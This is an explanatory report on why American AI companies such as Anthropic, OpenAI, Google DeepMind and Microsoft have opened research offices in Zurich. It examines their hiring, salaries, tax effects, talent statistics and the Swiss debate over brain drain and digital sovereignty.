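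In November 2026 the Zurich newspaper Tages-Anzeiger reported that Anthropic had rented about 2,500 square metres in the Fraumünsterpost, which opened in 1898 as the city's main post office. The newspaper's sources were people familiar with the letting, not Anthropic itself. The space has room for about 150 desks and should be ready in the first half of 2027, once the owner has finished renovating the building.

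Anthropic declined to comment, according to Netzwoche. But the property agent Colliers had announced earlier in the month that an international technology company was taking about 2,500 square metres in the building. The letting is therefore well established, and only the tenant's name depends on anonymous sources. The actual rent is not public, but Tages-Anzeiger estimated it at two million francs a year by multiplying the area by 800 francs per square metre, the advertised price for smaller units there.

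About 20 people on LinkedIn say they develop AI for Anthropic in Zurich, and roughly half of them joined in the six months before November 2026. If few people left in the meantime, the team took more than a year to reach ten and then doubled in half a year. The LinkedIn count leaves out staff in other kinds of jobs and anyone without an up-to-date profile, but the new office's 150 desks would still be several times what the present team needs. Anthropic has not said how many people it intends to hire, and it may have rented ahead of its needs in a city where it expects to grow.

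### Google's severance offer

Google still employs far more people in Switzerland than any of these newcomers. Stanciuc, summarising a Reuters report of November 2026, puts its Swiss staff at about 5,000. That is the same round number as before the 2023 layoffs, and it is too rough to show whether Google has since gained or lost a few hundred people.

In mid-June 2026 Google opened a voluntary exit programme in several of its Swiss divisions. It had begun making such offers in the United States in 2025, and in June 2026 it also extended them to Canada, France, Germany and Japan. Employees who left under the Swiss programme received one month's salary for each year of service, up to twelve months. Applicants received an answer by mid-July, and the first left in August.

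Reuters could not find out how many people accepted. One source said at least four people on a team of about 50 had signed up. If that 8 per cent rate were typical, several hundred people would have left, more than in the 2023 layoffs. But this is only one team, and the source may have mentioned it because so many people there had applied.

IT Reseller's *Google weitet freiwilliges Abfindungsprogramm auch auf die Schweiz aus* attributes the programme to the high cost of AI, which Google has to offset with savings elsewhere. Google said only that it was supporting its "important work ahead". Its finance chief has often named AI and cloud computing as areas where it wants to keep hiring, and DeepMind's exclusion from the Swiss offer is consistent with that. Participation was voluntary, though Google has at least once followed such an offer with job cuts in the same division. Microsoft, which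 also employs researchers in Zurich, offered buyouts to 60,000 employees in late October 2026, but it is unclear whether its Zurich researchers were among them.

### DeepMind's work in Zurich

DeepMind was hiring in Zurich at about the time other parts of Google were offering people severance to leave. On 16 June 2026, a job board published Google's advertisement *Research Scientist, Frontier AI, DeepMind* (2026). The job is to lead research on the next generation of multimodal models, especially architectures that combine images and text, and to develop tests for such models. Applicants need 15 years' experience of leading research. Beyer, Kolesnikov, Zhai and Houlsby, who worked in this field, had left DeepMind about a year and a half earlier. The advertisement does not call the job a replacement, but it shows that DeepMind had not given up the subject in Zurich when they left.

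A second advertisement, with a deadline in March 2026, is for product work. Google DeepMind seeks a *Software Engineer, Personalization, Gemini App* to make Gemini, Google's AI assistant, more personal. The engineer would improve how the models select relevant facts about a user and use them in answers or when operating other software. The work runs from the first experiments to the release of features, some of which reach hundreds of millions of people. Research and product development were already closely linked when Google set up its Zurich machine-learning group in 2016, and evidently still are.

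Both advertisements include DeepMind's general statement that safety and ethics are its highest priority, but neither job is in safety research. Two vacancies are too few to represent all of DeepMind's work in Zurich, and the size of its staff there is not public.

The documented research at the newer offices is very similar. DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft all work in Zurich on models that handle images or sound as well as text. OpenAI's office began with the same subject, and Apple's Zurich researchers were publishing on it by 2024. Such similarity is to be expected when companies recruit from the same small group. The table lists the offices by opening date. Its staff figures measure different things, so they show only the rough scale of each office.

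| Company | Opened in Zurich | Known size | Date of figure | Documented work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, including DeepMind | 2004 | about 5,000 in all of Switzerland | November 2026 | software products; multimodal models and the Gemini app at DeepMind |
| Meta | 2016 | unknown | – | computer vision for headsets; Beyer's work since 2025 not specified |
| Apple | by 2017 | unknown | – | models combining text and images (as of 2024) |
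| OpenAI | December 2024 | unknown; three founders left in June 2025 | – | multimodal research at first; customer projects in the 2026 vacancies |
| Microsoft's AI division | February 2025 | three named researchers | February 2025 | audio and vision |
| Anthropic | February 2025 | about 20 AI developers | November 2026 | apparently pre-training of multimodal models |

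## Why companies choose Zurich, and what Switzerland gains and loses

OpenAI and Anthropic both explained their Zurich offices by praising the city. Mark Chen, OpenAI's senior vice-president of research, called it "a leading European technology center" in a statement reprinted in Greater Zurich Area's *OpenAI opens subsidiary in Zurich*. Anthropic called it a "top hub for research talent", according to Swissinfo's *How US heavyweights can help grow the Swiss AI sector*. Both companies already had offices in London and Dublin, so the praise does not explain why they added one in Zurich.

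### How dense the talent is

Promoters of Switzerland often cite a figure of 110.5 AI researchers and developers per 100,000 inhabitants. *Switzerland tops the 2026 Stanford AI Index for AI talent density* (2026), published by GGBA, an agency that recruits companies to western Switzerland, presents it as the highest in the world. The figure comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of AI statistics, which took it from the data company Zeki. Stanford calls these people "authors and inventors".

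Zeki identifies people who have contributed to AI research, datasets or new models, and uses public career profiles to determine which country each person lives in. It found about 9,980 in Switzerland. The data cover 21 countries and exclude China, so they do not support the claim "highest in the world". Stanford HAI explains in an appendix that Zeki assumes people who have not updated their profiles still live in their last known location.

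Singapore is almost level with Switzerland, at 109.5 per 100,000. The gap is about 85 people in Switzerland, so a modest number of outdated profiles could reverse the order. Switzerland's lead over larger countries is much safer, with the United States at 64.8, Germany at 58.1 and the United Kingdom at 49.6. Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland extends its lead technologies reshaping global economy* puts Swiss density at twice that of both the UK and the US, but on Stanford's figures it is 2.2 times the British density and only 1.7 times the American.

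Switzerland ranks differently under a broader definition. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), a study by the European think tank Interface, also counts software and data specialists who work with AI. Switzerland has 3.25 such people per 1,000 inhabitants, compared with 4.19 in Ireland and 6.94 in Singapore. Switzerland seems to be stronger in research than in the wider AI workforce.

Zeki also counts company staff as well as academics, so Google's researchers in Zurich raise the figure that is supposed to explain why companies come. Stanford's list of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 is less affected, because it assigns each organisation to the country of its headquarters, so a paper by Google's Zurich staff alone would count as American. This list suggests that the Swiss research base is strong even without the foreign companies. Seven of the papers involved Swiss organisations and eight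 involved German ones, although Germany has about nine times as many inhabitants.

### Universities, and people who already lived there

The companies fund research at ETH and offer its students internships and mentors, according to Netzwoche's *Big Tech buhlt um die besten KI-Talente der Schweiz* (2026), which summarises an article in the newspaper NZZ am Sonntag. Google gave 500,000 francs in 2026 to the ETH AI Center, the university's central institute for AI research. Google also provided money and mentors to three doctoral researchers at ETH. It recruits students at hackathons and meetings run by a campus club that belongs to its worldwide developer network. Some people have worked for both ETH and one of the companies, including Marc Pollefeys, who worked at Microsoft.

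The sums are small for the companies. Google's 500,000 francs is less than the top salary Anthropic advertised for a single researcher in Zurich. The money matters more to the ETH AI Center, where fellowships for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers are central to the work. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, the ETH Foundation asks donors to support these fellowships. Google probably benefits mainly from early contact with people it may want to hire.

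But a good university was not enough to attract the newest offices. EPFL's AI Center in Lausanne had 1,000 students and postdoctoral researchers when OpenAI and Anthropic came to Switzerland, but both companies chose Zurich. Marcel Salathé, the centre's co-director, told Swissinfo he hoped the newcomers would start to spread to French-speaking Switzerland.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft's AI division began their Zurich offices with a group of DeepMind researchers in the city, and Lausanne had no such group. The simplest explanation of the 2024 and 2025 openings is that the companies wanted particular people and opened offices where those people lived. OpenAI's later hiring fits this explanation. After the founders of its Zurich office left, it advertised its research jobs in other cities, even though ETH was still nearby.

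The universities still matter. Google came to Zurich partly because of them, and an office that opens for three people can also start hiring locally, as Anthropic appears to have done. But the universities influenced the newest offices mostly indirectly, through two decades of hiring by Google.

### What the researchers earn

In April 2026, Anthropic advertised a salary of 280,000 to 680,000 francs for researchers and engineers on its Zurich pre-training team, according to IamExpat's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Pre-training* (2026). In The Local's *American firm offers huge wages to recruit Zurich-based AI specialists* (2026), the Swiss economics professor Michael Siegenthaler said that a "veritable bidding war" seemed to have broken out and that he did not consider the salaries unrealistic. The AI consultant Mike Schwede said in the same article that top-tier positions typically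 require a PhD and original publications. Anthropic's advertisement requires only a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, so the lower part of the range may be open to people without a doctorate.

*Mit diesen Megalöhnen lockt KI-Riese Anthropic in Zürich* (Benn, 2026) puts the top of Anthropic's pay range at almost six times the average pay of an AI engineer in Switzerland, which is about 113,600 francs. The bottom of the range is about two and a half times that average, which is still a lot for a Swiss start-up or university to match.

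The Zurich salaries are ordinary for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Pre-training*, an advertisement for the same kind of job in San Francisco, offers $350,000 to $850,000. That is about 292,000 to 708,000 francs at the exchange rate Benn used in November 2026, or 4 per cent more than in Zurich. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling* (2026), for a similar research job in London, offers £260,000 to £630,000, which equals the Zurich range at about 1.08 francs to the pound.

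In all three cities, the top of the salary range is about 2.4 times the bottom, so Anthropic probably uses one pay scale and adjusts it slightly for each location. If so, hiring in Zurich saves it very little on salaries, and cheap labour cannot be why it has an office there. Researchers in Zurich can, however, earn nearly a Californian salary without leaving Europe.

### What taxes are worth

Low taxes, a common explanation for why foreign companies come to Switzerland, benefit a research office less than one might expect. Because the office usually has no customers of its own, its parent company reimburses its costs and adds a markup, and the office pays corporate tax only on the markup.

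If an office costs 100 million francs a year and its parent company pays it that amount plus 8 per cent, the office receives 108 million and makes a profit of 8 million. A difference of ten percentage points in the tax rate then changes its tax bill by 0.8 million francs a year, which is 0.8 per cent of its costs and slightly more than one salary at the top of Anthropic's range.

The table applies approximate 2025 rates to this office, before any research deduction. The Swiss rates combine federal, cantonal and municipal taxes. Each of the 26 cantons, Switzerland's member states, sets part of the combined rate, which is why Zug's is much lower than neighbouring Zurich's.

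| Location | Corporate tax rate | Tax on a profit of 8 million francs |
|---|---|---|
| Zug | about 12% | 0.96 million |
| Dublin (large groups) | 15% | 1.2 million |
| Zurich | about 20% | 1.6 million |
| London | 25% | 2.0 million |

Zurich also has a research deduction, which lets a company deduct up to 150 per cent of its qualifying research costs when calculating cantonal and municipal tax. The canton's special reliefs together cannot remove more than 70 per cent of the taxable profit. The example office would reach that limit, because its research costs are many times its profit. It would pay cantonal and municipal tax on 2.4 million francs instead of 8 million. Federal tax would stay the same, and the overall rate would fall to roughly 12 per cent.

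Since 2024 Switzerland has collected a top-up tax from large multinational groups that pay less than 15 per cent tax on their profits there. This limits how much companies can save through the deduction or by moving to Zug. But the rules exempt some profit, based partly on local wages, so an office with a big payroll and a small profit might owe only a little extra.

In May 2025 voters in the canton of Zurich rejected a cut in the basic corporate tax rate from 7 to 6 per cent. The cut would have lowered the overall rate, including municipal and other taxes, by about 1.5 percentage points and saved the example office about 100,000 francs a year. Apple and Anthropic both took more space in the city after the vote, and OpenAI has concentrated its European research in London despite the higher rate there.

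The calculation would be very different if a company held the rights to its models in Switzerland and booked the income from them there, because hundreds of millions in profit could then be involved. The companies' arrangements are not public, but where the researchers are based does not by itself determine who owns their work.

Income tax makes a bigger difference. A single person with a taxable income of 400,000 francs pays roughly 130,000 francs in the city of Zurich, 80,000 in Zug and 165,000 on the equivalent income in London. For a hundred researchers at that income, the gap between Zurich and London is about 3.5 million francs a year, over four times the 0.8 million in the corporate example. Swiss residents pay income tax where they live, and Zug is less than half an hour from Zurich by train. These savings go to the employees and help the company only by making recruitment easier.

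### Permits, chips and regulation

Swiss work quotas do not apply to citizens of the European Union, but they do apply to most other foreigners. The main national quota for workers from outside Europe was 8,500 permits in 2025, for all occupations. Anthropic offers help with visas in its Zurich job advertisement but says it cannot obtain one for every role and candidate. Someone who already holds a Swiss residence permit can often change employers without using up a quota place, which is another advantage of recruiting from Google's Zurich office.

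In January 2025 the US government announced limits on exports of advanced AI chips and left Switzerland off its list of 18 exempt countries. Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance* reports an estimate by CH++, a Swiss non-profit, that the country could have bought about 16,500 of the best chips from 2025 to 2027. Alps, the national supercomputer, already uses 10,752. Rahul Sahgal, who runs the Swiss-American Chamber of Commerce, feared that the limits would also reduce American investment in research centres.

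In May 2025, two days before the limits were due to take effect, the US Commerce Department announced that it would rescind them. They would have hurt Swiss universities more than the foreign offices, because a researcher at Google or Anthropic can train a model on the company's computers in another country, while ETH depends heavily on machines in Switzerland.

Switzerland is also outside the EU's AI Act. Hans Gersbach, co-director of the KOF Swiss Economic Institute, argued that "slightly leaner regulation" than the EU's could help make the country a global AI hub. In February 2025 the Swiss government decided to join the Council of Europe's AI convention and adapt its laws sector by sector instead of copying the Act. The advantage for a research office is small, because the Act applies to companies that put an AI system on the EU market, wherever they built it, and largely exempts research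 and testing done before the system is released.

### Brain drain or exchange

Andreas Krause, who heads the ETH AI Center, told NZZ am Sonntag in October 2026 that a large share of its graduates move to big technology companies. The newspaper called this a brain drain. Krause considers it a problem for Switzerland's digital sovereignty, meaning the country's ability to run important digital systems without depending on foreign companies.

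That phrase covers two losses, because some graduates go to the United States while others join the same companies in Switzerland, as Netzwoche notes. Those who stay still pay Swiss taxes and can teach, change jobs or found a company in the country. Krause's objection applies to both groups, because a model built for an American company belongs to that company even if it was built in Zurich.

NZZ am Sonntag reports that there is no exact count of the graduates who join these companies. Krause is well placed to know where his own fellows go, so his observation is good evidence about the most sought-after researchers. It is weak evidence about Swiss computer science graduates in general, because his centre is a small and very selective part of ETH.

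Migration figures do not show a large loss of people. Stanford HAI puts Switzerland's net flow of AI authors and inventors at 0.25 in 2025, as a twelve-month average, so arrivals and departures nearly cancelled out. Germany's figure was −2.4 and Canada's −7.1. But the best graduates could still be leaving Switzerland while less accomplished people arrive, and the figure leaves out anyone who moves from ETH to Google within Zurich.

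In 2025, 35.8 per cent of Switzerland's AI professionals had taken their first degree in the country, up from 32.7 per cent a year earlier, according to Interface. Other countries had therefore paid for the first degrees of nearly two-thirds of them, which weakens the complaint that Switzerland trains people at its own expense for the benefit of others. The rise suggests that more Swiss-trained people are staying, although the share would also rise if fewer people came from abroad.

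Those who welcome the companies expect money and knowledge to flow back to Switzerland. Alexander Brunner, a business consultant, told Swissinfo that the connection with the American AI industry was developing into "a symbiotic relationship". Salathé hoped that some of the biggest companies of the future would start in the region, and recalled that Switzerland built no leading industry on the World Wide Web, which was invented at CERN in Geneva.

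Jobs, above all Google's, are the best-documented benefit. The income tax on them probably raises far more than the corporate tax on an office whose parent company reimburses its costs. On the figures above, ten researchers in Zurich, each with a taxable income of 400,000 francs, together pay about 1.3 million francs. The example office, with costs of 100 million francs, pays at most 1.6 million in corporate tax. The known research funding, such as Google's gift to the ETH AI Center, is much smaller.

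The evidence on start-ups is harder to interpret. AI is one of the leading fields among companies founded out of ETH research, according to About Switzerland, and AI and machine learning account for one in four new Swiss companies in advanced technology, according to Switzerland Global Enterprise. Neither figure shows how many founders had worked at Google or another foreign company, so neither measures what the offices contributed. A 2023 report by the media group Startupticker found that the median investment in AI start-ups was lower in Switzerland than in almost any other country. Foreign companies also buy some successful start-ups. Nvidia, for example, came to Zurich by buying Animatico.

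Digital sovereignty would be difficult even if every graduate stayed with a Swiss employer. Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s uphill climb to AI sovereignty* reports public spending of about 100 million francs on Alps and 20 million through 2028 on the Swiss AI Initiative, which produced the open language model Apertus. At Anthropic's Zurich salaries, the 20 million would pay between 29 and 71 researchers for one year. Salathé calls control over the whole supply chain, including chips, "completely impossible for a small country like Switzerland". He wants far more public investment and criticises the government for cutting research budgets instead. Brunner proposes that large Swiss companies buy more of their AI from Swiss suppliers.

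The disagreement depends largely on where the graduates would work if the Zurich offices did not exist. The offices take people away from Swiss companies and ETH if most graduates would otherwise work there, but keep people in Switzerland if most would otherwise move to California. ETH could learn a lot by publishing its AI graduates' first employers and places of work for the years before and after OpenAI and Anthropic arrived.
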